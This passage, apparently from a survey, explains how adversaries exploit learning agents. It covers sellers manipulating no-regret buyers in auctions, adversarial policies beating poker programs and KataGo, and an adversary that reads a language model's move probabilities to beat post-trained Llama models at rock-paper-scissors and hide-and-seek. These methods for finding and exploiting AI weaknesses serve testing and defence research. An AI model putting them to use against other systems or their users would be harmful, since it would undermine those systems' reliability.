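The same weakness appears in auctions, a more practical setting. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a seller that offers one item per round to a buyer that bids using a learning algorithm. The paper cites earlier work that found most bidders' behaviour in Bing advertising auctions largely consistent with no-regret learning.

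In their example, the buyer gets a new private value for the item each round. The value is 1/4 with probability 1/2, and 1/2 or 1 with probability 1/4 each, so the item is worth 1/2 on average. A seller who sets a fixed price can earn at most 1/4 a round on average, for instance by charging 1/4 and selling every time, or by charging 1 and selling a quarter of the time.

The seller instead lets the buyer bid either 0 or 1. A bid of 0 gets nothing and costs nothing. A bid of 1 always gets the item, which is free in the first half of the match and costs 1 in the second half. The buyer keeps separate scores for each value it might have, and a mean-based buyer keeps bidding 1 as long as that bid's score is positive.

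- With a value of 1, it never loses by bidding 1, so it bids 1 throughout.
- With a value of 1/2, it gains 1/2 each time in the first half and loses 1/2 each time in the second. The bid's score reaches zero only at the end, so it also bids 1 throughout.
- With a value of 1/4, it gains 1/4 each time and then loses 3/4. It stops bidding 1 after two thirds of the match.

In a match of T rounds, the seller sells every item at a price of 1 between the halfway point and the two-thirds point, earning T/6. In the last third it sells half the items and earns another T/6. Its revenue over the whole match averages 1/3 per round, more than the 1/4 from a fixed price.

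Braverman and colleagues prove that with a wider choice of bids, the seller's average revenue against any mean-based buyer can come arbitrarily close to the item's full expected value, which is 1/2 in this example. The buyer ends up with almost no surplus even though it has no regret. The same auction works for every distribution of values, so the seller doesn't need to know how much the buyer values the item. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to several mean-based buyers whose values come from the same distribution.

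These auctions are unusual because the buyer has to consider bidding above its value. If it never does, the seller can still beat a fixed price but can't always get everything. In the example, a price that starts at 1/2 and drops to 1/4 after a third of the match earns 7/24, about 0.29 a round. Rubinstein and Zhao (2024), in *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners in First-Price Auctions*, study a different auction, in which an adversary bids against the learner for an item and the higher bidder pays its own bid. If the learner's value is fixed and public, the adversary can't beat its Stackelberg value against a mean-based learner. If the learner draws a new private value each round, the adversary can beat its Stackelberg value in some auctions.

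### Swap regret

The learner in the three-move game had no regret about any single move, but it would have gained by replacing only some of its moves. Swap regret measures this as the most the learner could have gained by choosing a replacement for each move and using it every time it had played that move. Replacing right with middle would have gained the learner 4,500 points in that match, so its swap regret is 4,500, or 0.45 a round.

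A no-swap-regret learner keeps its average swap regret close to zero in a long match. Deng and colleagues prove that, in the long run, an adversary can then average no more than the Stackelberg value, the most it can earn when the learner best responds. Their proof groups the rounds by the move the learner played and considers the adversary's average mixture of moves in each group. If the learner's move were a poor response to that mixture, replacing it throughout the group would have gained a lot. Low swap regret therefore means that any move the learner played often was close to a best response to the mixture in its group. So, apart from an error that disappears over time, the adversary can't earn more than the Stackelberg value in any group, or in the match as a whole.

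The argument also shows why a learner with only two moves is safe. The only possible replacements are to play all left, play all right, or swap the two. The gain from swapping is the sum of the gains from the other two replacements, so low external regret keeps all three small.

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) proves the converse. If an algorithm's swap regret can reach R, then in some game an adversary can earn R/2 more than its Stackelberg total. Only an algorithm with low swap regret can therefore keep opponents close to their Stackelberg total in every game.

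Mean-based learners are slow to abandon moves that once did well, but forgetting old rounds faster does not always protect a learner. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) gives a three-move game in which a faster learner, projected gradient ascent, also loses. This algorithm shifts its move probabilities in the direction that would have improved the last payoff, and it has low regret over every stretch of consecutive rounds. An adversary can keep the learner cycling through its moves by switching its own move each time the learner plays one with certainty. The adversary then averages 1/2 a round, more than the Stackelberg value of 1/3.

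Known algorithms guarantee swap regret of order √(TN log N) over T rounds with N moves, compared with √(T log N) for external regret, so the swap regret bound is weaker when there are many moves. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) points out that the adversary's payoff can take a very long time to fall to the Stackelberg value. This limit may therefore offer little protection in a match of 300 rounds.

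Even in the long run, the adversary can still get the Stackelberg value. In the two-move game above, it would get about 3.5 a round against a no-swap-regret learner, compared with 2 at equilibrium.

### When the learner has private information

The auction is a Bayesian game, in which the learner has a private type, such as the value it puts on an item. Mansour and colleagues study a version where the learner draws a new type each round. They show that in some games an adversary can beat its Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round even if the learner uses the natural defence, which is to run a separate no-swap-regret algorithm for each type.

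Their solution, polytope swap regret, measures what the learner could have gained by replacing some plans with others. A plan specifies a move for every type, such as "bid 1 if the item is worth 1 and otherwise bid 0". The learner only chooses move probabilities for each type separately, and several mixtures of plans can produce the same probabilities, so the definition uses the mixture with the least regret. If this regret is low, the adversary can't beat the Stackelberg value in the long run. Rubinstein and Zhao later proved that low polytope swap regret is also necessary for this guarantee, provided no type is vanishingly rare.

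The number of plans grows quickly. With 3 moves and 10 types, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The running time of Mansour and colleagues' algorithm grows with the number of plans, and they conjecture that this can't be avoided in general.

An opponent can also discover and exploit a type that stays the same throughout the match. In Okumura (2026), *Robust Learning with Private Information*, a seller first finds out what the buyer is willing to pay and then charges it. Suppose the buyer values each item at either 0.2 or 0.4, with equal probability. The best fixed price earns the seller an average of 0.2. But if the seller starts with a price of 0.3, a buyer that learns will soon buy often if its value is 0.4 and rarely if its value is 0.2. The seller can then set a price just below the buyer's value for the rest of the match. Over a long match, the seller's average approaches 0.3 and the buyer keeps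 almost nothing.

Okumura proves that every no-external-regret algorithm is vulnerable to this, including those with no swap regret. The earlier no-swap-regret guarantee still holds for the buyer's value, because a seller that knew that value from the start could get the same amount by committing to a price. But the guarantee doesn't keep the seller from learning the value.

In Okumura's remedy, the buyer first explores for a short time in a way that doesn't depend on its own value, and uses the results as a baseline. It then learns normally, but stops trading permanently if the seller's later behaviour differs too much from the baseline. A seller that wants to keep trading therefore has to behave as if its policy were fixed. In the long run, the buyer gets at least what it would have received under the seller's best fixed offer.

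### Finding the best manipulation

The examples so far had simple schedules, but finding the best schedule in a large game can be very hard. Deng and colleagues describe the task as steering a point whose coordinates are the scores of the learner's moves. Each adversary move pushes the point in a different direction. The learner's play depends on which score is highest, so the adversary wants to keep the point in regions that are profitable for the adversary for as long as possible. Deng and colleagues left open how to compute the best route.

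Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, prove that no efficient method exists for games in general, under a standard assumption. Their theorem fixes two constants, α and β, each greater than 0 and at most 1. The learner plays Hedge for T rounds with a learning rate of 1/T^(1−α), and each side has at most T^β moves. All payoffs lie between −1 and +1. If P ≠ NP, no algorithm whose running time is polynomial in T can always find a sequence of adversary moves that earns at least:

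the highest total of any sequence − cT + o(T)

Here c is a positive number that doesn't depend on T, and o(T) is an error that grows more slowly than T. P ≠ NP is the widely held conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but impossible to find efficiently. The proof turns a version of the travelling salesman problem into a game against Hedge, so an efficient way to manipulate Hedge could also be used to find short tours.

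Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis extended the result to a broad class of deterministic mean-based learners. It holds for each such learner, even if the adversary can tailor its method to that learner and use mixed strategies.

These results give a learner limited protection. They apply to the worst games in a family whose number of moves grows with the length of the match, not to small games such as the three-move example. Assos and colleagues point to earlier work that gives an efficient method against Hedge when each side has two moves. The theorem also rules out only near-optimal play. An adversary can fall well short of the best total and still win much more than its Stackelberg value, as the two-phase schedule does without any search.

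### Counting how the opponent would have reacted

External and swap regret are both calculated from what the learner would have earned by playing differently against the moves the adversary actually made. But an adversary that reacts to the learner would have made different moves if the learner had played differently. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) argues that external regret has no natural interpretation against such an adversary.

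In its original form, policy regret compares the learner's total with what it would have earned by playing one move throughout, if the adversary had responded to that move as the match went on. Suppose both players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma use tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's last move. With the usual payoffs, they both earn 3 a round. Against an opponent that cooperated every time, defecting would have earned 5 a round, so each player has an external regret of 2 a round. But if one of them had defected throughout, the other would have started defecting in round two, and the defector would have earned 5 once and 1 in every later round. Neither player therefore has any policy regret about cooperating.

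A learner can't keep policy regret low against every opponent. For example, an opponent could reward the learner forever if its first move is rock and never reward it otherwise. A learner that starts with paper can't undo the mistake, and another opponent could reward paper instead. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* proves this kind of impossibility for learners that see only the payoff of their own move, when the opponent's memory is unlimited. If the opponent remembers only a limited number of rounds, the learner can divide the match into blocks longer than that memory and repeat one move throughout each block. The payoffs in each block then mostly reflect how the opponent responds to steady play. This makes low policy regret possible, although the learner improves more slowly.

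A single repeated move is a weak standard of comparison in a game where the best strategies react. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, introduce repeated policy regret, which compares the learner with strategies that respond to the history and can change during the match:

repeated policy regret = expected total of the best allowed strategy, with the opponents reacting to it − the learner's expected total

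They express it in losses instead of payoffs, which reverses the order of the subtraction. In their prisoner's dilemma, learners that minimise external regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 a round, while two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6 with low repeated policy regret. This measure includes the future cooperation that a move gains or loses, so it is relevant to language-model agents that try to shape how other learners play.

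Liu and colleagues also prove that a learner can keep this regret low only if the strategies used for comparison don't change too quickly, and both those strategies and the opponents have imperfect memories. For their algorithms, they assume that the influence of past rounds fades exponentially. This means that changing what happened more than k rounds ago can alter the probability of any move only slightly, and by exponentially less as k grows. One of the algorithms also requires opponents to change their strategies slowly.

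Many adaptive adversaries violate the memory assumption. For example, an adversary that counts all the learner's past moves and always plays the best response to them gives old rounds as much weight as new ones. When two responses are nearly tied, one extra play of rock hundreds of rounds earlier can determine which one it plays next. The algorithms' guarantees don't hold against this adversary.

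## Poker and Go programs facing an opponent built to beat them

Most poker and Go programs stop learning before they play, so an adversary can't steer their learning as it can with Hedge, but it can still search for situations they misjudge. Researchers have built adversaries that do this against some of the strongest programs in both games, and these adversaries won far more than ordinary opponents had.

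### Poker programs that looked evenly matched

In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players each hold two private cards and share five public cards, which appear over four rounds of betting. A player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise by any amount up to their remaining chips. Before each hand, one player puts in a fixed bet, the big blind, and the other puts in half as much. The players swap these roles after every hand, so the equilibrium value is zero and an adversary's average winnings are its extraction rate.

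Researchers measure poker results in milli-big-blinds (mbb, thousandths of a big blind) per hand. A player that folds every hand alternates between losing 1,000 and 500, an average of 750. Professionals consider 50 a sizeable winning margin.

Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, far too many to compute an exact best response. The leading programs of the mid-2010s calculated an approximate equilibrium for a smaller game, which treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. During play, they matched each real situation to the nearest one in the smaller game. The top three programs in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition all worked this way, and their matches with each other were decided by less than 24 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. The margins could be that small because the programs played close to equilibrium, or because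 they were not designed to exploit each other's mistakes.

### Local best response

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced local best response, a low-compute adversary for testing poker programs. It requires the probability that the program takes each action with each hand it might hold. It uses these probabilities to track the program's range, which is the probability of each possible private hand.

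At the start, all 1,225 pairs of cards that the program could hold are equally likely. After each of the program's actions, the adversary multiplies the probability of every hand by the chance that the program would take that action with that hand, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If the program always raises with two aces but raises only one time in ten with a seven and a two, a raise makes any particular pair of aces ten times as likely as any particular seven and two.

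The adversary then picks the most profitable action under a simple assumption. The program may fold to the adversary's next bet, but otherwise neither side bets again and the better hand wins. Folding is worth 0, and the other actions are worth:

value of calling = wP − (1 − w)c

value of raising by b = fP + (1 − f)[w′(P + b) − (1 − w′)(c + b)]

Here P is the pot, c is the cost of calling, and w is the adversary's chance of winning against the program's current range. f is the probability that the program folds to the raise, and w′ is the adversary's chance of winning against the hands the program doesn't fold.

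Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds, there is nothing to call and w is 0.4. Staying in without betting is worth 4 big blinds. If a bet of 10 would make the program fold 60% of the time, and the adversary would win only 20% of the time against the remaining hands, betting is worth 6 + 0.4 × (0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 10) = 4.4, so the adversary bluffs.

Lisý and Bowling ran this adversary for 100,000 hands against each program in several settings. In some settings it could only fold or call, while in others it could choose among 56 bet sizes. They sometimes made it call through the first two rounds before choosing its own actions. The table gives its winnings in mbb per hand.

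| Program | Fold or call only | 56 bet sizes from round 1 | 56 bet sizes from round 3 | Most won in any setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 619 | 5,062 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 574 | 4,675 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 763 | 3,763 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,429 | 3,302 | 3,302 |
| Program that distinguishes every hand | −424 | 1,607 | 2,403 | 2,403 |

Every competition program tested lost more than four times the 750 it would have lost by folding every hand. Slumbot finished second in the 2016 competition and beat third-place Act1 in their match, but it lost more to the adversary than Act1 did. The test did not include Baby Tartanian8, which won that competition.

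Most of the losses came from treating different hands as the same. The adversary won thousands from the competition programs even when it used only bet sizes that their small games almost always included. The program in the last row distinguishes every hand, but its plans cover only pot-sized and all-in bets, and it lost 2,403 when the adversary bet other amounts.

### Why the true figure could be higher

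The adversary's assumption about later play affects only which actions it chooses. Its winnings come from hands played by the normal rules, so they still give a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

The lower bound that local best response gives can be far too low. Against a player that always calls, the best response waits until all the cards are out and goes all in whenever it is more likely than not to win. With stacks of 200 big blinds, this earns about 50 big blinds a hand. Local best response earned only 34, because it went all in as soon as its chance of winning passed one half, even though later cards could lower that chance. When Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the third round, it earned 49. Waiting also raised its winnings against Slumbot from 763 to 3,763 mbb.

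The adversary can lose even to an exploitable program. When the adversary used only pot-sized and all-in bets against the program that distinguishes every hand, it lost 536 mbb per hand. An exact calculation showed that the best response limited to those bets would have won 90 mbb per hand.

### DeepStack

Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, reported a very different result for their own program, which won an average of 492 mbb per hand over 44,852 hands against 33 professionals in late 2016. DeepStack calculates a strategy for the current cards and bets before each action, instead of preparing a complete strategy in advance. It looks a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the value of what follows.

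Local best response failed to win from DeepStack in any setting tested, and lost more than 350 mbb per hand to it. This leaves the lower bound on DeepStack's exploitability at zero. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that DeepStack may be much less exploitable than the older programs, or that its weaknesses may take a deeper search to find. The program that distinguishes every hand also beat local best response in some settings, but lost heavily to it when the bet sizes changed. Testing DeepStack with a variety of bet sizes makes it less likely that a similar weakness was missed.

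A theorem also supports the claim that DeepStack is hard to exploit. If the neural network's error is below ε and the program runs T rounds of calculation before each action, its exploitability is below k₁ε + k₂/√T, where k₁ and k₂ depend only on the game. But to save time, the version that played the professionals considered only a few bet sizes, and the theorem doesn't cover that shortcut.

Libratus, which beat four professionals in January 2017, recalculated its strategy during play, but only near the end of a hand. Poker researchers later adopted local best response as a standard test of how much an opponent could win from a program. Timbers and colleagues note that the test is still sensitive to its settings. Against one later program, local best response did anything from losing 867 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand to winning 46, depending on which bets it could make.

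### Adversaries that learn a best response

Local best response relies on an assumption specific to poker. The responder from Timbers and colleagues, which outperformed local best response against a random player, replaces that assumption with a neural network that learns from play. If the program's strategy is frozen, the program is part of the environment, so finding the best response becomes an ordinary learning problem with one learner.

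Before each move, the adversary simulates many continuations of the game. It draws the program's hidden cards from the exact range, chooses the program's replies using the program's own strategy, and uses the network to estimate the value of the positions it reaches. The results of the games are then used to improve the network. The same method works in Go, where there are no hidden cards to track.

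Against a reconstruction of Slumbot, this adversary won 1,259 mbb per hand. Local best response had won 522 and 763 mbb per hand from the original Slumbot when it chose its own actions from the first round, but up to 4,020 when it had to wait until a later round. The learned adversary found a large weakness without tuning when to start choosing its actions, but it still won far less than a best response would.

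Timbers and colleagues also tested two versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns Go by playing against itself. One version beat the other in about 77% of their games, but the adversary won roughly 40% of its games against the stronger version and only 20% against the weaker one. A developer who chose between them by head-to-head results might therefore have picked the more exploitable program.

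That ranking is uncertain because both figures turned out to be well below what an adversary could achieve. Training the adversary in stages, starting against an AlphaZero that barely searched ahead, raised its win rate to around 90%.

Learning a best response takes a lot of computation, and each of these experiments used about 130 of Google's specialised AI chips. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) point out in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* that the training must start again for each opponent. The method therefore suits testing a program but is too slow for an adversary that meets a new one mid-match. Their own work builds on restricted Nash responses, which limit the adversary's risk.

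### The KataGo adversaries

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, released in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues set out to beat it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, then searches possible continuations. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

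The adversary started with a randomly initialized network and trained on games against frozen copies of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, since the goal was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers first trained it against early, weaker versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

Their first adversary was trained for 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, using 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by exploiting a quirk of scoring. A game of Go ends when both sides pass. Under the computer rules that KataGo used, an area doesn't count as a player's territory while enemy stones remain in it. The adversary left stones in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed as though it had already won, and the adversary passed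 too, ending the game with the higher score. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A second adversary, which they trained against the patched program, found a much more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into building a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, about 14% of KataGo's own total. It won these shares of its games against the unpatched KataGo:

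| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, and the players take each colour equally often, the equilibrium value is zero. A 97.3% win rate is then an extraction rate of about 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. More search helped KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs. A conventionally strong player would have beaten the adversary but lost to KataGo.

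### Defences and the adversaries that beat them

Once its training ends, such an adversary plays a fixed strategy, and KataGo could learn to beat it. In December 2022 the KataGo team began starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new KataGo network using 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the improved networks, and it started winning again with a slightly different version of the same attack.

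Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two further defences. They trained new adversaries against each defended program. The table combines their results with the May 2023 result.

| Defence | Program | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions | KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
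| Practice from ring positions | KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice from ring positions | KataGo, December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from ring positions | KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Retrained KataGo | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Retrained KataGo | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of neural network | New Go program | 65,536 | 78% |

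The adversary that won 91% of its games led KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a place where the rule against repeating a board position kept KataGo from recapturing. This attack didn't use a ring. Training the adversary took 6% as much computing as training KataGo. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

In each round of the nine-round defence, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final program could beat all the earlier adversaries, but the last one still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits. Another adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, won 81% of its games at 512 visits after training with less than 5% of the compute used to train the program. Both adversaries used variations on the ring that a human would find no harder to defend against than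 the original.

Still, this defence gave KataGo some protection at high search settings. The adversary that won 81% at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, even after much more training. The original adversary, by contrast, had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at high search settings. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a full defence might be possible if varied attacks could be generated with less computing.

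The last defence in the table tested an explanation for the weakness. KataGo and similar programs use convolutional networks, which process the board in small patches and combine the results. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails when the group forms a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits, but an adversary still beat it using ring-shaped groups. They now suspect that self-play training causes the weakness, because a program that faces only itself may never reach the positions it misjudges.

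### How much access the adversary needs

These adversaries had access that few ordinary opponents get. Local best response needs the program's action probabilities for every possible hand, and the KataGo adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position and practise against a frozen copy. Timbers and colleagues acknowledge that if real opponents can't probe a program this way, its results in ordinary matches may deserve more weight.

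Experience with both games suggests that these weaknesses are hard to find without such access. In 2015 a team of professionals beat Claudico, another poker program that relied on a simplified game, by 91 mbb per hand. That was a large margin by human standards, but local best response won thousands of mbb per hand from similar programs. Go players had used KataGo heavily for about three years, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring weakness before them.

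Anyone can download and run an open-source program like KataGo, and a weakness found in one program can also work against others. Wang and colleagues' adversary, trained only on KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but the adversary loses to amateurs, and ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against leading professionals, so the adversary could hardly have won any games by ordinary play.

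Against unfamiliar programs, people did better with the attack than the adversary did. They can use it without access to KataGo, which was needed only to discover it. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team, learned the method from records of the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used ring attacks to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

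An adversary also needs fewer practice games against a frozen copy than against a program that repairs its weaknesses between games. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* compares how many games an adversary needs to keep its chance of choosing an attack that no longer works at or below ε. That number grows with log(1/ε) against a program that never changes, but with 1/ε against one that may adapt. Cutting the chance from 10% to 1% therefore takes about twice as many games in the first case and ten times as many in the second. An adversary with a downloaded copy can practise as much as it likes without prompting repairs, provided the copy still matches the program it will face.

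## An adversary that reads a language model's move probabilities

Anyone who can run a language model on their own computer can read the probability of each move before the software draws one. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) gave an adversary this access and measured how much it won from ten related models. Models turned into chat assistants lost more than the models they were built from.

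A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers then apply post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and to give the answers people prefer. West and Potts took Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (8B and 70B), and compared each with four post-trained versions:

- Tulu-SFT used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers.
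- Tulu-DPO used direct preference optimisation, which makes the better of two answers more likely.
- Tulu-Full combined both methods with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers.
- Llama-Instruct is Meta's own version. It combined the first two methods with rejection sampling, which trains the model on the best of several answers it has generated.

### The two games

Each model played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors. The prompt named the game, listed the rounds so far and asked for the next move. Before each round, the adversary ran the model on the same prompt and, for each move, added up the probabilities of the tokens that could begin its name. It then played the move that beats the model's most likely move. Because it read the probabilities directly, it didn't need any rounds to learn how the model played.

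In the hide-and-seek game, the model chose one of seven hiding places, and the adversary searched the one the model was most likely to choose. A model that chooses each place with equal probability is found one time in seven, so its wins minus its losses average 0.714 per round. The adversary's equilibrium value is therefore −0.714 per round, and its extraction rate is 0.714 minus the model's average score.

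| Model | Rock-paper-scissors: won, tied, lost (%) | Extraction rate | Hide-and-seek: wins minus losses (%) | Extraction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 8B | 26.3, 25.9, 47.9 | 0.22 | 33.8 | 0.38 |
| Llama-Instruct, 8B | 20.9, 21.3, 57.8 | 0.37 | −13.0 | 0.84 |
| Tulu-DPO, 8B | 23.2, 18.7, 58.1 | 0.35 | −50.0 | 1.21 |
| Tulu-SFT, 8B | 26.0, 22.5, 51.4 | 0.25 | −18.2 | 0.90 |
| Tulu-Full, 8B | 21.3, 17.3, 61.4 | 0.40 | −55.2 | 1.27 |
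| Base, 70B | 34.4, 16.2, 49.4 | 0.15 | 51.0 | 0.20 |
| Llama-Instruct, 70B | 17.0, 15.9, 67.1 | 0.50 | −38.0 | 1.09 |
| Tulu-DPO, 70B | 21.2, 23.6, 55.2 | 0.34 | −30.2 | 1.02 |
| Tulu-SFT, 70B | 26.4, 25.9, 47.7 | 0.21 | 6.2 | 0.65 |
| Tulu-Full, 70B | 22.3, 21.8, 55.9 | 0.34 | −33.6 | 1.05 |

The base model lost least at both sizes and in both games. At 70B, it lost 0.15 a round in rock-paper-scissors, while Llama-Instruct lost 0.50. The most an adversary could win is 1 a round in rock-paper-scissors and 1.71 in hide-and-seek. Llama-Instruct lost 50% of the maximum in rock-paper-scissors and 64% in hide-and-seek.

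These losses are too large to be due to luck. Cautiously counting each of the 500 games as one observation gives a margin of error of 0.11 a round, and even the 70B base model lost more than that. The differences between models are less certain. At 8B, Tulu-SFT lost only 0.04 more than the base model, about twice the standard error if the rounds are roughly independent.

Larger models weren't always harder to exploit. The base and Tulu models lost less at 70B than at 8B, but Llama-Instruct lost more in both games.

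### Predictability after a win, a tie or a loss

West and Potts measured a model's predictability in each round as the probability of its most likely move, which they call determinism. In rock-paper-scissors, determinism ranges from 1/3, when the model is equally likely to play each move, to 1, when it is certain to play one of them. An adversary that counters the most likely move wins the round with this probability, so a model's average determinism should be close to the share of rounds it lost. The base models' determinism was usually near 0.5, and they lost 48 to 49% of their rounds. Every post-trained model was more predictable in some rounds than the base models ever were, and the 70B Llama-Instruct was sometimes almost certain to play a particular move.

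Exploitability depends on both determinism and how the remaining probability is divided between the other moves. A player that chooses rock half the time and paper half the time loses an average of 0.5 a round to an adversary that always plays paper. A player that chooses rock, scissors and paper with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 has the same determinism, but an adversary can win an average of at most 0.17 a round from it.

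All the post-trained models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. The base models were slightly less predictable after a tie than after a loss, and about equally predictable after a win and a loss. The way the rounds were selected probably doesn't explain the post-trained models' pattern. A model loses most often when it is predictable, so if predictable periods lasted several rounds, the model would tend to be more predictable after losses, not less.

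West and Potts compare the pattern to people becoming more confident after a good result. Wang and colleagues note that people also tend to repeat a winning move and change a losing one. But determinism measures only how concentrated a model's choice is, not whether these models repeated their winning moves.

This pattern means that a model's predictability can change during a match, depending on who is winning. Suppose a model's likeliest move has probability 0.6 after the model loses and 0.8 after it wins or ties, and the other two moves are equally likely. An adversary that counters the likeliest move earns 0.4 a round after a model loss and 0.7 otherwise. Against this adversary, the model has just lost in about two thirds of rounds, so the adversary earns an average of 0.50 a round. An opponent that plays at random wins only a third of the time, so the model is usually in its more predictable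 state. The model's one-round exploitability then averages 0.60, although the random opponent only breaks even on average.

A weak opponent can therefore make a model more predictable without gaining from it, and a tester who looked only at the score would miss the change. The ten-round games are too short to show whether a long winning run makes a model even more predictable. West and Potts also compared only the results of the previous round.

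### What the adversary could still have won

West and Potts' adversary chose the move most likely to win each round, which isn't always the move with the highest average payoff. An adversary that always chose the move with the highest average payoff would have earned at least as much per round from the same histories. Against the 70B base model, West and Potts' adversary won 49.4% of rounds, lost 34.4% and tied 16.2%. If it had played the model's likeliest move in those rounds, it would have tied 49.4%, won 34.4% and lost 16.2%, earning 0.18 a round instead of 0.15. That difference could be luck, and different results would have changed the later prompts. But the test may slightly understate how exploitable this base model is. The same change would have reduced the adversary's winnings from each of the other nine models.

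The adversary's estimates of the model's move probabilities were also approximate, because they were based only on the first token of the reply, while the researchers took the model's actual move from the full text. Errors in these estimates could have made the adversary choose worse moves.

The adversary also ignored how its move would affect the next round. An adversary that planned ahead might gain little from the pattern after wins and ties. In the example above, it could play the model's most likely move after each loss, hoping for a tie that makes the model more predictable. It would average 0 in those rounds and 0.7 in the others, so its overall average would fall from 0.50 to 0.35.

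An adversary might win more by planning around the rest of the history. The prompt lists every earlier move by both sides, and some histories may make the model's next move almost certain. An adversary with a copy of the model could simulate continuations and steer towards those histories, much as Timbers and colleagues' adversary searched ahead in poker and Go. The measured winnings are therefore a lower bound on what an adversary with this access could win.

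An ordinary opponent sees only the moves and can learn little from ten rounds, but it could still look for simple habits. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) looked for such habits in six language models playing 50-round matches, sorting each choice by whether it repeated, beat or lost to the model's previous move.

Some models are so predictable that an opponent can exploit them without seeing their move probabilities. Vidler and Walsh (2025), in *Playing games with Large language models*, had copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play single rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each other. Across seven prompts, the model chose rock 77% of the time, paper 12% and scissors 11%. Someone who always played paper would have averaged 0.66 points a round, with a win worth 1 and a loss −1. Telling the model to choose randomly raised the share of rock to 90%.

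### Whether post-training is the cause

At each size, West and Potts compared models built from the same base, so differences in size or original training data can't explain the results. But the prompts also differed, which could explain part of the gap between base and post-trained models. The post-trained models received their usual chat formatting, and Llama-Instruct's prompt also described it as an expert at following human instructions. The base models received plain text, sometimes with slightly different wording.

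The three Tulu models used the same chat format, so format can't explain the differences between them. Tulu-DPO and Tulu-Full both lost more than Tulu-SFT at each size, by 0.09 to 0.15 a round in rock-paper-scissors and 0.32 to 0.40 in hide-and-seek. This is good evidence that some kinds of post-training make Llama 3.1 more exploitable than others do.

A lower effective temperature doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In a separate test, West and Potts asked the models for a random whole number from 0 to 10. Both the base and post-trained models chose 7 most often, but the post-trained models favoured it by a much larger margin. The researchers then raised the temperature of the post-trained 8B models until their next-token probabilities were at least as spread out as the base model's. The post-trained models' numbers were still less evenly distributed than the base model's, because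 much of the extra probability went to text that wasn't a valid answer. The researchers ran this check only on number choice, not on the games.

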